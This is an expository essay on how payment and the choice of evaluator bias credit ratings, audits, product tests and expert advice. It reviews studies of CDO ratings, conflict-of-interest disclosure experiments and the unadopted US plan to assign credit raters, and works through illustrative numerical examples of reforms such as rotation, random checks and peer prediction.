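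*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) compares the ratings of 916 CDOs with the results of the rating agency's own model. An earlier version of the paper reports that the AAA tranches were on average 12.1% larger than the model implied. At that rate, if the model supported a $500 million tranche, the agency would have approved about $560 million.

The model's unadjusted results would have been a better guide than the adjusted ratings, and the CDOs with the largest adjustments later suffered the most severe downgrades. If analysts had good reasons for their adjustments, the ratings should have become more accurate. The agency also made its largest adjustments where the seller most needed help, on CDOs for which the model allowed the smallest AAA tranches.

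Competition seems to have made this worse. According to *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, agencies adjusted their ratings upwards when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient. AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one of them, whereas they should have defaulted less often if sellers had merely been shopping among honest agencies. Shopping does happen in the market for ordinary corporate bonds, where Kronlund (2019), in *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?*, found that new bonds are more likely to carry ratings from agencies that tend to favour the issuer.

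Conflicts of interest explain only part of the disaster. *Credit Rating Crisis* (2009) finds that S&P's ratings were somewhat inflated, but identifies heavy reliance on statistical models as one of the main causes. Those models didn't allow for an economic downturn that would make many borrowers default together. The 12.1% figure measures only how far an agency departed from its model, so it excludes errors in the model itself. An agency with no wish to please sellers could still have rated many CDOs too highly by using the same model.

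A rating agency's owners, like its clients, can influence its ratings. Moody's became a listed company in 2000, and two investors, Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors, together held about 23.5% of it over the following decade. *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015) found that Moody's rated bonds from important companies in these investors' portfolios more favourably than S&P did, especially when the investors had large or long-standing holdings. Both agencies were charging issuers by then, so the source of the fee can't explain the difference.

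### When reputation protects the reader

*An Empirical Analysis of Changes in the Relative Timeliness* points to evidence that the source of payment affects an agency's ratings, even though its business depends on investors trusting it. The paper also sets out a common defence of paid evaluators, which is that no single fee is worth losing their reputation. According to *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025), some critics argue that payment by issuers distorts an agency's incentives so much that neither its reputation nor the threat of penalties is an effective deterrent.

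The evidence suggests that payment by an interested party distorts ratings, but only to a limited extent. S&P raised its ratings by a fifth of a category when issuers began to pay for them, and a company with nothing to fear could have raised them much further. Concern for its reputation may well have held S&P back, although professional pride could have had the same effect.

A simple calculation suggests when reputation should be enough to keep a rating agency honest. Suppose an agency earns 100 a year from ordinary bonds, which it rates honestly. A new type of security appears, and the agency can earn money from it only by rating it leniently. If investors discover the leniency, the agency loses the new income and some or all of its ordinary business. As in the earlier examples, each year's income is worth 0.9 times that of the year before. These figures are illustrative.

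| Chance of discovery each year | Ordinary business lost on discovery | Yearly income from the new security above which leniency pays |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | All | 90 |
| 10% | Half | 45 |
| 2% | All | 18 |
| 2% | Half | 9 |

In the first row, the agency stays honest unless rating the new security would bring in almost as much as all its other work. In the last row, a tenth as much is enough to tempt it to be dishonest. Reputation therefore protects investors best when mistakes are discovered quickly, when clients leave a discredited agency, and when no single product is too profitable.

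Ordinary corporate bonds meet these conditions fairly well. Companies default every year, even in good times, and anyone can compare the defaults with the ratings. CDOs met them poorly because they were new and the defaults that would expose a lenient rating were likely to come all at once, in a downturn that might be years away. By then, an analyst could have collected many bonuses and moved to another job.

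An evaluator also loses less from being found out if clients need its reports whether or not anyone believes them. A plant in Gujarat that submits no audit risks closure, so it has to buy one even though the regulator thinks the audits are useless. Regulations and private contracts also refer to credit ratings, so some demand for ratings continues even when investors no longer trust them.

Reputation helps only if the people who choose the evaluator want accuracy. Duflo and colleagues observe that auditors under the old system had a reason to become known for leniency, because that won them clients. A driver who needs a certificate to keep an old car on the road has a similar reason to look for a lenient garage, and competition between garages would then reward a reputation for leniency. In a related paper, however, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors in Gujarat who were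 known for accuracy could charge more, perhaps because cleaner plants wanted a report that the regulator would believe.

DeAngelo's argument about large audit firms implies that reputation works better in concentrated markets. Duflo and colleagues accept this, but they think recent American history suggests that even these markets need regulatory oversight.

Projects selling carbon offsets hire their own verifiers, as plants in Gujarat hired their own auditors. The Gujarat figures can't simply be applied to offsets, but reputation is probably a weak safeguard in that market. The size of an offset depends on how much a project would have emitted without the payment, which nobody can measure, so a verifier's mistakes may never come to light. A buyer who mainly wants to announce that it has offset its emissions also has little reason to look for a strict verifier.

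## What disclosure of the payment changes

Where reputation is a weak safeguard, regulators often require evaluators to disclose who pays them. This is inexpensive, but the evaluators still receive the payment. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011) observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy on conflicts of interest includes disclosure, and that some include nothing else. In theory, someone relying on a report who knows about the payment can discount the report by the right amount. In experiments, however, people usually discount too little, and some advisers exaggerate more after disclosing their interest.

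### What secrecy costs

Imagine 1,000 heater models. Independent laboratories test 700 of them, and captured laboratories, which do whatever the manufacturer wants, test the other 300. Half the models in each group are good. The independent laboratories pass 90% of the good models and 10% of the bad ones, while the captured laboratories pass every model. The figures here and in the other worked examples below are illustrative.

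| Laboratories | Good models passed | Bad models passed | Chance that a passed model is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 315 | 35 | 90% |
| Captured | 150 | 150 | 50% |
| All | 465 | 185 | 72% |

If the payments are secret, a buyer who suspects nothing will take every pass to mean a 90% chance that the heater is good. A buyer who knows that 30% of laboratories are captured, but not which ones, should put the chance at 72%. If the payments are disclosed, she can put it at 90% when the pass comes from an independent laboratory and 50% when it comes from a captured one, which is the same chance she would give an untested heater, since half of all models are good.

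Suppose a buyer gains 10 from a good heater and loses 30 from a bad one, so she should buy only if the chance of a good one is at least 75%. Unsuspecting buyers buy all 650 models that pass and lose 900 in total. Buyers who know how common capture is, but not which laboratories are captured, buy nothing. If the payments are disclosed, buyers choose only the 350 models that independent laboratories passed and gain 2,100 in total.

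Secrecy also harms honest laboratories. If well-informed buyers will pay 100 for a heater that is certainly good and nothing for a bad one, then with disclosure they will pay 90 for a heater passed by an independent laboratory and 50 for one passed by a captured laboratory. Without disclosure, they will pay 72 for either.

Disclosure affects which laboratory a manufacturer chooses, even when the manufacturer knows its heater is good. If payments are disclosed, a good heater sells for an average of 82 after an independent test, allowing for a 10% chance that it fails, and 50 after a captured one. If payments are secret, the averages are 65 after an independent test and 72 after a captured one, so makers of good heaters have the same reason as other makers to avoid independent laboratories. If captured laboratories ran half of all tests, a heater that passed would have only a 63% chance of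 being good.

The calculation assumes that buyers know how a captured laboratory behaves and that the laboratory behaves the same way after disclosing the payment, but either assumption could be wrong.

### Advice from someone whose motives are unclear

In Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the standard model of biased advice, an adviser knows something the reader doesn't and wants the reader to act as if the truth were somewhat different. The reader knows about this bias but can't verify what the adviser says.

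A disclosed conflict of interest makes a report less precise, but buyers learn nothing from the report only if the conflict is large. For example, suppose a heater's safety score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, and buyers know the laboratory would like them to believe a figure 10 points above the true one. Buyers can't trust an exact score, because if they subtracted 10, the laboratory would add 20, and so on. But they can trust a laboratory that says only whether the score is above or below 30. Buyers then estimate 65 or 15. A laboratory with a heater that scores exactly 30 would like buyers to believe 40, which is halfway between those estimates, so it gains nothing by lying. With a bias of only 2 points, the laboratory could use up to five grades and still be believed. With a bias of 25 points or more, buyers should ignore the report.

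Morgan and Stocken (2003), in *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations*, find that any uncertainty among investors about a stock analyst's incentives prevents her from conveying everything she knows, even if she is honest. This can lead to broad rating categories like those that brokerages use. Under some conditions, honest analysts can credibly deliver bad news but never good news. The same happens in the heater example because captured laboratories never fail anything. Buyers can therefore fully believe a failure even when payments are secret, but a pass could have come from an honest laboratory or a captured one.

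Buy recommendations were common enough to raise doubts. Cain's doctoral dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, cites research showing that analysts issued about six "buy" recommendations for every "sell" in the early 1990s and about fifty by the end of the decade. Eleven of the 16 analysts who followed Enron still rated it a "buy" or "strong buy" less than a month before it filed for bankruptcy.

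In *When mandatory disclosure hurts*, Li and Madarász (2008) find many cases in which both the adviser and the reader do better if the adviser's bias stays hidden. One case is when some advisers want the reader to believe too much and others too little.

Suppose half of all laboratories secretly work for the manufacturer and want buyers to overestimate the heater's score by 30 points, while the other half secretly work for a rival and want buyers to underestimate it by 30. Buyers who knew which laboratories worked for whom would ignore them all, because each bias is above 25 points. When buyers don't know, a report of "high" can raise their estimate from 50 to 66, and "low" can reduce it to 34. The manufacturer's laboratories report "high" for any score above 20 and the rival's only for scores above 80, so a "high" report is still more likely when the score is high. Buyers' typical error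 is then about 24 points, compared with about 29 if they ignored the reports.

Disclosure can also make readers too suspicious of silence. *Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest* (2022) models an expert who may know nothing. When the expert is silent, the reader can't tell whether the expert is ignorant or hiding bad news. A reader who knows that the expert wants to make things look good will assume the worst, which is a mistake if the expert has nothing to report. The model implies that mandatory disclosure hurts the reader when the bias is small.

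These results show that more information doesn't necessarily help, but they aren't a strong case for secrecy in paid evaluation. The example with two kinds of laboratory depends on their having opposite biases, whereas the party that pays for a certificate nearly always wants a pass. The models also assume that readers reason perfectly, so experiments are a better guide to what disclosure does in practice.

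### Coin jars and house prices

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested disclosure on 147 Carnegie Mellon students, randomly assigned as advisers or estimators. In each of six rounds, an adviser closely examined a jar of coins, knowing that it held between $10 and $30, and suggested a value. An estimator read the suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and guessed the value.

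Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. In one group, advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate. In the other two, advisers earned more when the estimator guessed too high. This incentive was hidden from estimators in one of those two groups and disclosed in the other, in a note in large bold type under the advice. Advisers also recorded a private estimate, which earned them a bonus if it was accurate.

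| Average in dollars | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | 15.62 | 16.79 | 16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | 16.48 | 20.16 | 24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | 14.21 | 16.81 | 18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | 5.25 | 5.14 | 6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | 1.64 | 1.59 | 1.25 |

Disclosure raised advisers' average suggestion by $4. Estimators who knew about the conflict moved further from the advice, but only by about $2.50, and that difference could have been due to chance. With disclosure, estimators made larger errors and earned less, while their advisers earned more.

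The jars held $18.16 on average, so the average guess of estimators who knew about the conflict was almost exactly right. This was an accident, because students tended to underestimate the coins and the exaggerated advice offset the error. But the guesses about individual jars were further off, probably because estimators who distrusted the advice fell back on their own poor impressions. The experiment isn't an ideal test of disclosure, since discounting the advice could lead people away from the truth.

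In a second experiment, reported in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011), 261 people estimated the selling prices of four houses in Pittsburgh, which had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers without a conflict of interest suggested about $204,000 on average, those with a hidden conflict suggested $236,000, and those who had to disclose their conflict suggested $255,000. Each estimator kept the same adviser for all four rounds and learned some of the true prices along the way. Disclosure made estimators discount the advice significantly, which tended to bring their estimates closer to the true prices, but they still earned less than estimators who didn't know about the conflict.

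### Why advisers exaggerate and readers discount too little

Cain and colleagues propose two reasons why disclosure makes advice worse. One is strategic exaggeration. An adviser who wants someone to guess $20, and expects her to take $4 off his suggestion, will suggest $24. The other is moral licence. An adviser feels less guilty about misleading someone once he has warned her about the payment.

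Loewenstein and colleagues admit that strategic exaggeration isn't entirely logical, because an adviser who profits from exaggerating and has no scruples should already have exaggerated as much as possible. Their follow-up studies gave mixed support to this explanation. Many advisers who changed their advice after disclosure made it more biased, but a smaller group toned it down because they feared readers would dismiss an obvious exaggeration. The studies found stronger evidence for moral licence, as people judged giving misleading advice less unethical if the adviser had first disclosed the conflict.

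Readers discount too little partly because of anchoring, the tendency to make estimates too close to a number one has just seen. In an unpublished experiment that Cain describes, 112 students answered questions such as how many people lived in the United States, after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some learned that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, or too low. Others learned that it was random, or read a vague warning that its source may have wanted to influence them. None of the warnings significantly reduced the suggestion's effect on their answers. This suggests that telling readers the direction of a report's bias won't by itself let them correct for it.

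A reader would also need to know how much a payment affects an evaluator. Most people think of conflicts of interest as deliberate corruption, so they may not allow for bias that the evaluator doesn't notice. If disclosure itself makes the advice worse, readers have to allow for that too.

### Pressure to go along with the adviser

Disclosure can make people trust advice less but follow it more. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain showed this in an experiment, described by Loewenstein and colleagues, in which people chose between two lotteries. About 92% of people preferred the better lottery in a trial run. Some advisers received a lottery of their own only if the person they advised picked the worse one. When these advisers recommended the worse lottery, 52% of people followed the advice if they didn't know about the conflict of interest, and 81% did if the adviser had disclosed it.

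The people who received the disclosure said they trusted the advice less and were less happy with their choice. But many were uncomfortable rejecting the advice, because that would have implied they thought the adviser was corrupt. They also felt pressure to help the adviser get his prize once both knew he wanted it. The pressure fell when people learned of the conflict privately from someone else, made their choice out of the adviser's sight, or had time to think.

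A shopper who reads a certificate on a box is unlikely to feel this pressure, since the laboratory will never know what she bought. A company director who discusses a report with the consultant who wrote it, or an official who meets the same auditor every month, is more likely to feel it. They would do better to learn about payments from a public register and decide after the meeting.

### When disclosure restrains advisers

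Disclosure helped in other experiments. Church and Kuang (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, paired 202 students as advisers and investors. The investor predicted a hidden number, and the adviser, who had better information, earned more when the prediction was higher. Unlike the estimators in the coin-jar experiment, investors could refuse to invest, in which case the adviser earned no bonus. In some groups, investors could also pay 10 points to have the adviser fined 25 points if the advice was badly wrong.

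| Condition | Average bias in the advice | Average error of the investor's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Neither disclosure nor fines | 20 | 22 |
| Fines only | 20 | 23 |
| Disclosure only | 15 | 22 |
| Disclosure and fines | 10 | 14 |

Disclosure alone didn't make the advice more biased, and disclosure combined with fines cut the bias in half. Investors followed the advice closely in every group, so they gained because the advice was better, not because they interpreted it better. The threat of a fine worked even though advisers could expect to gain more from biased advice than they would lose. Only 15% of investors who knew about the conflict chose to have their advisers fined, so an adviser's expected loss from a fine was less than 4 points, while raising the investor's prediction by 20 would have earned the adviser 8 points.

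Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that such experiments make it unrealistically clear when an adviser is lying. In Church and Kuang's design, the experimenters knew the right answer and imposed the fine automatically. But a doctor who prescribes too many opioids can plausibly say, and may believe, that her patients needed them. Cain and Banker make the same objection to an experiment by Koch and Schmidt, in which disclosure reduced bias when advisers could build a reputation.

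This criticism is fair, but it applies to their side too. In the coin-jar experiment, advisers who disclosed their conflict suggested about $7 more than they privately estimated, so they were mostly exaggerating on purpose. Neither side's experiments show much about how disclosure affects an evaluator who sincerely believes her favourable report. Church and Kuang's result is most relevant where someone can establish the right answer afterwards, as the back-checks in Gujarat did.

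Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021), added reputational concerns to the coin-jar experiment and concluded that mandatory disclosure can still make matters worse. They suggest such a mandate may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients, but those clients are the people who rely on the advice. A heater laboratory competes for manufacturers' business, so it has much less reason to please buyers.

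Disclosure seems to work best when an evaluator can avoid the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) asked advisers to help someone else estimate how many dots in a large grid were filled. When advisers couldn't avoid being paid for high estimates, disclosure backfired again. They overstated the number by an average of 92 dots if they had to disclose the conflict and 29 if they didn't.

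In the next experiment, advisers could avoid the conflict of interest by choosing to be paid for accuracy. Without disclosure, 63% accepted the conflict, but only 33% did when they would have to disclose it. With disclosure, the average overstatement fell from 62 dots to 8, and the share of people who got within 10 dots of the right answer rose from 14% to 35%. Advisers who turned down the conflict earned less on average, and most gave ethical reasons. In a third experiment, voluntary disclosure worked about as well as mandatory disclosure. Readers learned when an adviser had chosen not to disclose, so not disclosing looked suspicious.

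A laboratory that depends on manufacturers' fees can't avoid the conflict of interest they create, and disclosing them might only make it feel entitled to be lenient. But it can refuse consulting work, contingent fees and shares in a client, and a rule requiring it to disclose these would give it a reason to refuse them.

Evidence from American medicine is mixed. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* reviews studies which found that a Massachusetts disclosure law reduced prescriptions of antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins, including cheap generic versions. The studies also found that the federal disclosure law had little effect on the average payment from drug companies to doctors, but the money went to fewer doctors in larger amounts. In states that publish payments, payments fell for doctors who received less than $100 and rose for doctors who received more. Disclosure may have deterred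 the doctors who had the least to lose by refusing payment.

### Doctors reading industry-funded trials

Readers may also discount a study too much when they learn who paid for it. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012) gave 269 specialists in internal medicine summaries of invented drug trials, varying each trial's rigor and what the summary disclosed about its funding. The doctors were less willing to believe and act on a trial if industry had paid for it, even if it was large and well designed. The Petrie-Flom Center (2012) reports that this worried the researchers, who thought a trial's credibility should depend mainly on its methods.

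The doctors had some reason to be sceptical, since good methods don't rule out a weak comparator or unpublished trials. But readers should discount a funded study less when its methods are rigorous. If a strict protocol limited a captured laboratory to passing 92% of good heaters and 15% of bad ones, a heater that passed would still have an 86% chance of being good. Buyers who ignored the result would lose nearly as much as if they had ignored an independent laboratory.

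The experiment may also exaggerate how sceptical doctors are in practice. NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), which defends the doctors, mentions that they knew the trials were invented and that the study was about funding disclosures. Two other randomised experiments found little reaction to disclosure. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* found no evidence that it had a large effect on general practitioners' confidence in a trial's conclusions. *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* found that it made no difference to how credible Dutch psychiatrists found a trial, although their general attitudes to the industry suggested it would. Psychiatrists who had received industry money or visits from sales representatives found the trial more credible than their colleagues did.

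Some doctors ignored the disclosure, and others discounted good and bad trials alike. A statement that industry paid for a trial gives readers little basis for judging whether the trial deserves less trust.

### What a usable disclosure contains

A buyer who reads "testing supported by the manufacturer" on a certificate learns that there was a conflict of interest, but not how strong it was or what it could have affected. To work that out, she needs answers to five questions.

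| Question | What the answer tells the reader |
|---|---|
| Who paid? | Which result the payer wanted, and whether the payer owns or competes with the maker of the product |
| How much? | How much the evaluator had to lose, especially compared with its total income |
| For which results? | Which findings the payment covered, and whether any of it depended on what they were |
| Who chose the test? | Whether the payer could pick an easy method, a weak comparator or an unusually good sample |
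| Who could stop publication? | Whether less favourable results might be missing |

The disclosed amount has to include expected future work as well as the current fee, because the hope of repeat business can be the larger incentive. Loewenstein and colleagues note that some people read a payment as a sign of professional standing, so disclosing it without context can even increase trust.

The right to stop publication matters even if every laboratory is independent. Suppose a manufacturer may order up to three tests and publish only a pass. A good heater will almost certainly pass at least once, but 27% of bad ones will too. A heater with a published pass then has a 79% chance of being good, instead of 90%. A disclosure should therefore also include the number of tests the manufacturer ordered, and someone other than the manufacturer needs to be able to check it.

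In 2012, a group of medical journals and drug companies made ten recommendations, including that reports of industry-sponsored research give readers fuller access to the protocol and that authors confirm they could see all the data (amednews, 2012). These two help answer the last two questions, which a statement about money alone would leave open.

A standard form that requires an answer to every question would make omissions easy to notice, as in Sah and Loewenstein's third experiment. The payer should also report its payments separately, so that others can check disclosures against its records. American law requires drug and device manufacturers to report certain payments they make to doctors and teaching hospitals, and the reports go into a public database. In *Characteristics of physicians receiving large payments from pharmaceutical companies*, Norris, Holmer and colleagues (2012) compared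 payment data from seven companies with what doctors had disclosed in their publications.

Even with complete answers to all five questions, the reader still has the anchoring problem, because she has seen the paid evaluator's number. In one of the experiments Loewenstein and colleagues describe, people took a single piece of conflicted advice almost at face value, whether or not they knew about the conflict. They discounted it properly only when they received unbiased advice at the same time, knew which was which, and could see that the conflicted advice was clearly biased. For a heater, that would mean printing the result of an independent back-check next to the score the manufacturer paid for.

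## Separating payment from the choice of evaluator

Disclosure leaves the arrangement between a manufacturer and its laboratory unchanged. A regulator can change five parts of it separately: who chooses the laboratory, who pays it, whether its pay depends on the result, whether anyone repeats its measurements, and who bears the loss from a wrong report.

| Change | What it works against | What it leaves open |
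|---|---|---|
| Someone independent chooses the evaluator | Shopping for a lenient evaluator, and the evaluator's fear of losing the client | Bribes, carelessness, and extra reports that the client buys elsewhere |
| Someone other than the interested party pays | Threats to withhold the fee | The client's choice of a lenient evaluator, and the new payer's own interests |
| Pay does not depend on the result | Contingent fees, and rewards in the form of other work | Hope of repeat business, and bias the evaluator does not notice |
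| Someone measures the work again | Invented readings, bribes and unnoticed bias | Publication of only the best of several accurate results, and errors that both measurements share |
| The evaluator pays for wrong reports | Lies and carelessness that someone can prove | Errors that never come to light, and selection by the client |

### Choosing matters more than paying

In an earlier example, a pass was worth 25,000 dollars more to a laboratory than a failure, because it made future orders more likely. If a public fund paid the fees but the manufacturer still picked the laboratory, that difference would remain. If the manufacturer paid but a regulator picked laboratories by lot, the laboratory could expect the same future orders after either result, so the difference would disappear.

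Manns, in *Downgrading Rating Agency Reform* (2013), finds that many proposals for reforming credit ratings rest on the idea that the conflict comes from the issuer's power to choose its agency, and not necessarily from the issuer paying. The experiment in Gujarat changed both selection and payment at once, so it can't show which mattered more.

A laboratory that is assigned work at random has less reason to test carefully. Suppose a careful test costs it 5,000 dollars and a careless one costs 1,000. The laboratory then saves 4,000 dollars on each careless test and will receive just as many heaters next year. The regulator can respond by sending more work to accurate laboratories, but only if it can identify them. It can do this for heaters with back-checks. Credit ratings may take years to prove right or wrong, and even then the results are hard to interpret. Suppose two agencies each give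 a good rating to 50 bonds, and each bond has a 2% chance of default if the careful agency rated it and 4% if the lenient one did. The careful agency should expect one default, but the lenient agency has a 40% chance of seeing one or none.

Manns also warns that any standard for judging agencies could make them behave alike. They might shape their methods to do well on the standard instead of assessing risk better, and an agency that makes the same mistakes as its rivals can't score worse than they do.

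### The American plan to assign credit raters

In May 2010, the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for a plan by Senator Al Franken to stop banks from shopping for the highest rating on structured products, HousingWire reported. Structured products, such as CDOs, are securities backed by pools of loans. The Senate added the plan to the bill that became the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American reform after the financial crisis.

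The SEC's *Solicitation of Comment to Assist in Study on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2011) reprints the text of a plan under which issuers would still have paid the fees but would have had to ask a new board for their first rating. The board would have chosen the agency, perhaps by lottery or rotation, without considering the issuer's preference. Investors' representatives would have held a majority of the seats, and issuers and rating agencies would have had at least one each. The board would also have reviewed each agency's accuracy every year and could have given more work to those that did well.

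The plan would not have ended ratings shopping, because issuers could still have bought additional ratings. But they would have had to say which ratings came from an agency the board had assigned, so investors could have compared assigned ratings with purchased ones.

The Senate and the House of Representatives dropped the board when they negotiated the final bill. Manns says that opposition from the rating agencies led Congress to replace it with further study. CEPR (2015), a report from a Washington think tank that favoured the plan, adds that Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner apparently supported removing the board. The final Act required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to study the question and then create an assignment system, using the Senate's version unless the SEC found a better one.

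The SEC's staff finished the study in December 2012. According to the law firm Orrick, the study compared an assignment system with changes to an existing disclosure rule and with new ways of paying agencies, and recommended a roundtable as the next step. The SEC held the roundtable in May 2013 but has never created the system. The instruction to create it was still in the U.S. Code in August 2025.

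According to CEPR, the main substantive objection to the plan was that an assigned agency might not be qualified to rate the security. CEPR asked in response why a bank would sell a bond that a professional at a major agency couldn't understand. The plan also addressed this problem, since the board would have assigned only agencies it had approved for that type of security, and an agency could have declined a job.

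Other objections were more political. CEPR (2013) quotes press reports that there was little support in Washington for a new bureaucracy, and that the industry feared a board would set the criteria for ratings. Randazzo, then director of economic research at the Reason Foundation, told the SEC that the highly engineered system could have unintended consequences and that more competition would cost less. But agencies competing for CDO business had become more lenient, so adding competitors without changing who chooses among them could make ratings worse.

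The difficulty of measuring accuracy was probably the most serious obstacle. Without a good measure, the board would have had to rely on a lottery, which gives agencies no reason to improve. Manns adds that the Dodd-Frank Act had given the SEC so much else to do that it may have been reluctant to overhaul the industry.

### Rotating evaluators

A regulator can also let the client choose an evaluator but limit how long it may keep the same one. Under a 2013 European Union law, a rating agency can generally rate new re-securitisations (securities built from slices of other securitisations) from the same originator for only four years before it has to take a break. The European Commission had proposed much wider rotation of rating agencies. European law also makes listed companies change their audit firm, normally after ten years, although member states can allow longer.

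Rotation reduces what an evaluator can lose by upsetting a client. In an earlier example, a client worth 10 a year indefinitely was worth 90 in total to its laboratory. If the laboratory has to leave after three more years, the client is worth only 24. In the laboratory's last year, honestly reporting a failure costs it no future income from that client.

Rotating laboratories loses the outgoing laboratory's knowledge of the product. Suppose an experienced laboratory finds 90% of faults, and a new one finds 70% and reports them all. Rotation will then reveal more faults only if the experienced laboratory would have hidden more than 22% of those it found. Rotation is therefore a poor remedy where testing takes years to learn and evaluators are mostly honest.

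Rotation may also fail where evaluators are dishonest. Audit firms in Gujarat had to leave a plant after three years, but the plant chose the next firm too, so a reputation for leniency still brought in work. Rotation is also less useful when there are few evaluators. The SEC estimated in 2011 that the three largest agencies had issued about 94% of outstanding American ratings of structured products, so rotation might only have moved issuers among those three.

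### Finding a better payer

Until the early 1970s, the main rating agencies charged investors for subscriptions. Investors want to know whether a bond is safe, but each would prefer that someone else pay to find out. Suppose a rating costs $100,000 to produce and is worth $1,000 to each of 300 investors. Together they would gain $200,000 by buying it, but no single investor would pay the full cost, and anyone who sees a copy can use the rating for free.

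A compulsory fee solves this part of the problem. Charging each investor about 333 dollars would cover the cost, as would a small levy on sales of the bond. Someone still has to decide which agency gets the money. Manns describes a proposal that would let investors direct the fees to the agencies they consider most accurate, but he doubts that most investors have the information or the incentive to choose well. If comparing agencies costs an investor 2,000 dollars' worth of work and a better rating would gain it only 1,000 dollars, the investor will probably pick a familiar agency.

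Investors have interests too. They may want harsh ratings for bonds they are about to buy and generous ones for bonds they already own. Manns expects an agency owned by investors to face both temptations. He also doubts that large funds would want to share their research, because they make money by knowing things that other investors don't.

A government-owned agency would not depend on issuers, but investors might suspect it of favouring companies the government likes. Governments also issue bonds, so the agency could end up rating its owner. S&P did not have this conflict when it downgraded the United States in August 2011.

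### Limiting what else the evaluator can sell

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act left companies paying for their own audits and focused on limiting the other paid work they could give their auditors. It bars auditors from keeping an audit client's books, designing its financial systems, valuing its assets or running its internal audit. Auditors can still sell the client tax advice if its audit committee approves. This committee consists of directors who are independent of the company's managers, and the Act also makes it responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing the auditor.

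These rules are still in force. A manager can no longer reward a cooperative auditor with most kinds of consulting work, or blame her dismissal on a dispute over that work. But the company remains her client, and she still wants the committee to reappoint her. The committee's independence helps only if its members want bad news more than the managers do. Directors who approved a disastrous acquisition may not want an auditor to write down its value.

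### A corruptible expert and an honest outsider

Measuring everything twice is expensive, and the most knowledgeable evaluator is often closest to the interested party. *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1993) models shareholders who can use two kinds of auditor to monitor a manager. The internal auditor is free but may collude with the manager, while the external auditor never colludes but has to be paid.

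The shareholders can rely on the internal auditor's reports and have the external auditor check some of them at random. This can work even if the external auditor knows less. Suppose a manufacturer's own inspector finds every fault in its heaters and costs the regulator nothing, while an outside laboratory charges 20 per test and finds only 60% of faults. As in the earlier bribery example, a pass is worth 100 to the manufacturer, 80% of any bribe reaches the inspector, and he loses 500 if the laboratory exposes a fault he has hidden.

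A check on a heater with a hidden fault costs the inspector 300 on average, which is 60% of 500. The regulator therefore has to check about 27% of the heaters the inspector passes to outweigh a bribe of 80.

| Arrangement | Cost to the regulator per heater | Faults reported |
|---|---|---|
| The inspector alone, taking bribes | 0 | None |
| The outside laboratory tests every heater | 20 | 60% |
| The inspector, with random checks by the laboratory | About 5 | All |

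The laboratory finds fewer faults than the inspector, but it only has to find enough to make lying unprofitable for him. The arrangement needs a penalty he can afford to pay. If he also misses some faults by honest mistake, he will sometimes pay the penalty for those and may want higher wages in return.

Harsher punishment for the manager can make collusion harder to prevent because, as Kofman and Lawarrée find, it raises the bribe he is willing to offer. In the heater example, suppose each fault the inspector reports also costs the manufacturer a fine of 100. The manufacturer would then pay up to 200 to hide the fault, 160 of which would reach the inspector, and the regulator would have to check 53% of the heaters the inspector passes. That percentage would be lower if the manufacturer also paid the fine when the laboratory exposed the fault.

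Kofman and Lawarrée (1996), in *On the optimality of allowing collusion*, return to the problem that rewards for refusing bribes also go to auditors who would never take one. If only one auditor in ten would take a bribe, a regulator offering a bonus of 80 would pay ten bonuses, or 800, for each fault that would otherwise have stayed hidden. The regulator would do better to tolerate some bribery unless a hidden fault does more than 800 in harm.

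### Paying evaluators to predict each other

Random checks need an evaluator whom the regulator already trusts. Peer prediction is meant to work without one, by paying each evaluator according to how well her report predicts another evaluator's. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser designed it in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2004; journal version 2005) for cases such as product reviews, where the right answer may never be known.

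Paying two laboratories simply for agreeing can reward false reports, as an example using the paper's probabilities shows. Half of all heaters are good, and a test gives a favourable result for 85% of good heaters and 45% of bad ones. If laboratory A gets an unfavourable result, the heater is probably bad, but there is still a 54% chance that laboratory B's test will be favourable. If each laboratory earns 100 when their reports match, A can expect 54 for falsely reporting a favourable result and 46 for telling the truth.

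Peer prediction instead turns A's report into a forecast of B's. The regulator calculates a 71% chance that B will report a favourable result if A does, and a 54% chance if A reports an unfavourable one. The regulator pays A using a scoring rule, a formula that gives a forecaster the highest average payment when her forecast matches her real beliefs. Each payment below is 200 plus 100 times the natural logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to B's actual report.

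| A's report | Payment if B reports a favourable result | Payment if B reports an unfavourable result |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 166 | 76 |
| Unfavourable | 138 | 123 |

If A's result was unfavourable and B is honest, A can expect 131 for the truth and 124 for a lie. If A's result was favourable, A can expect 140 for the truth and 134 for a lie. A doesn't have to do these calculations, but it has to trust the regulator to do them properly.

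Miller and colleagues suggest that larger payments can outweigh an outside interest. If A would gain 60 in future orders from a favourable report, the 7 it earns by being honest is too little to stop it lying, but payments nine times as large would be enough.

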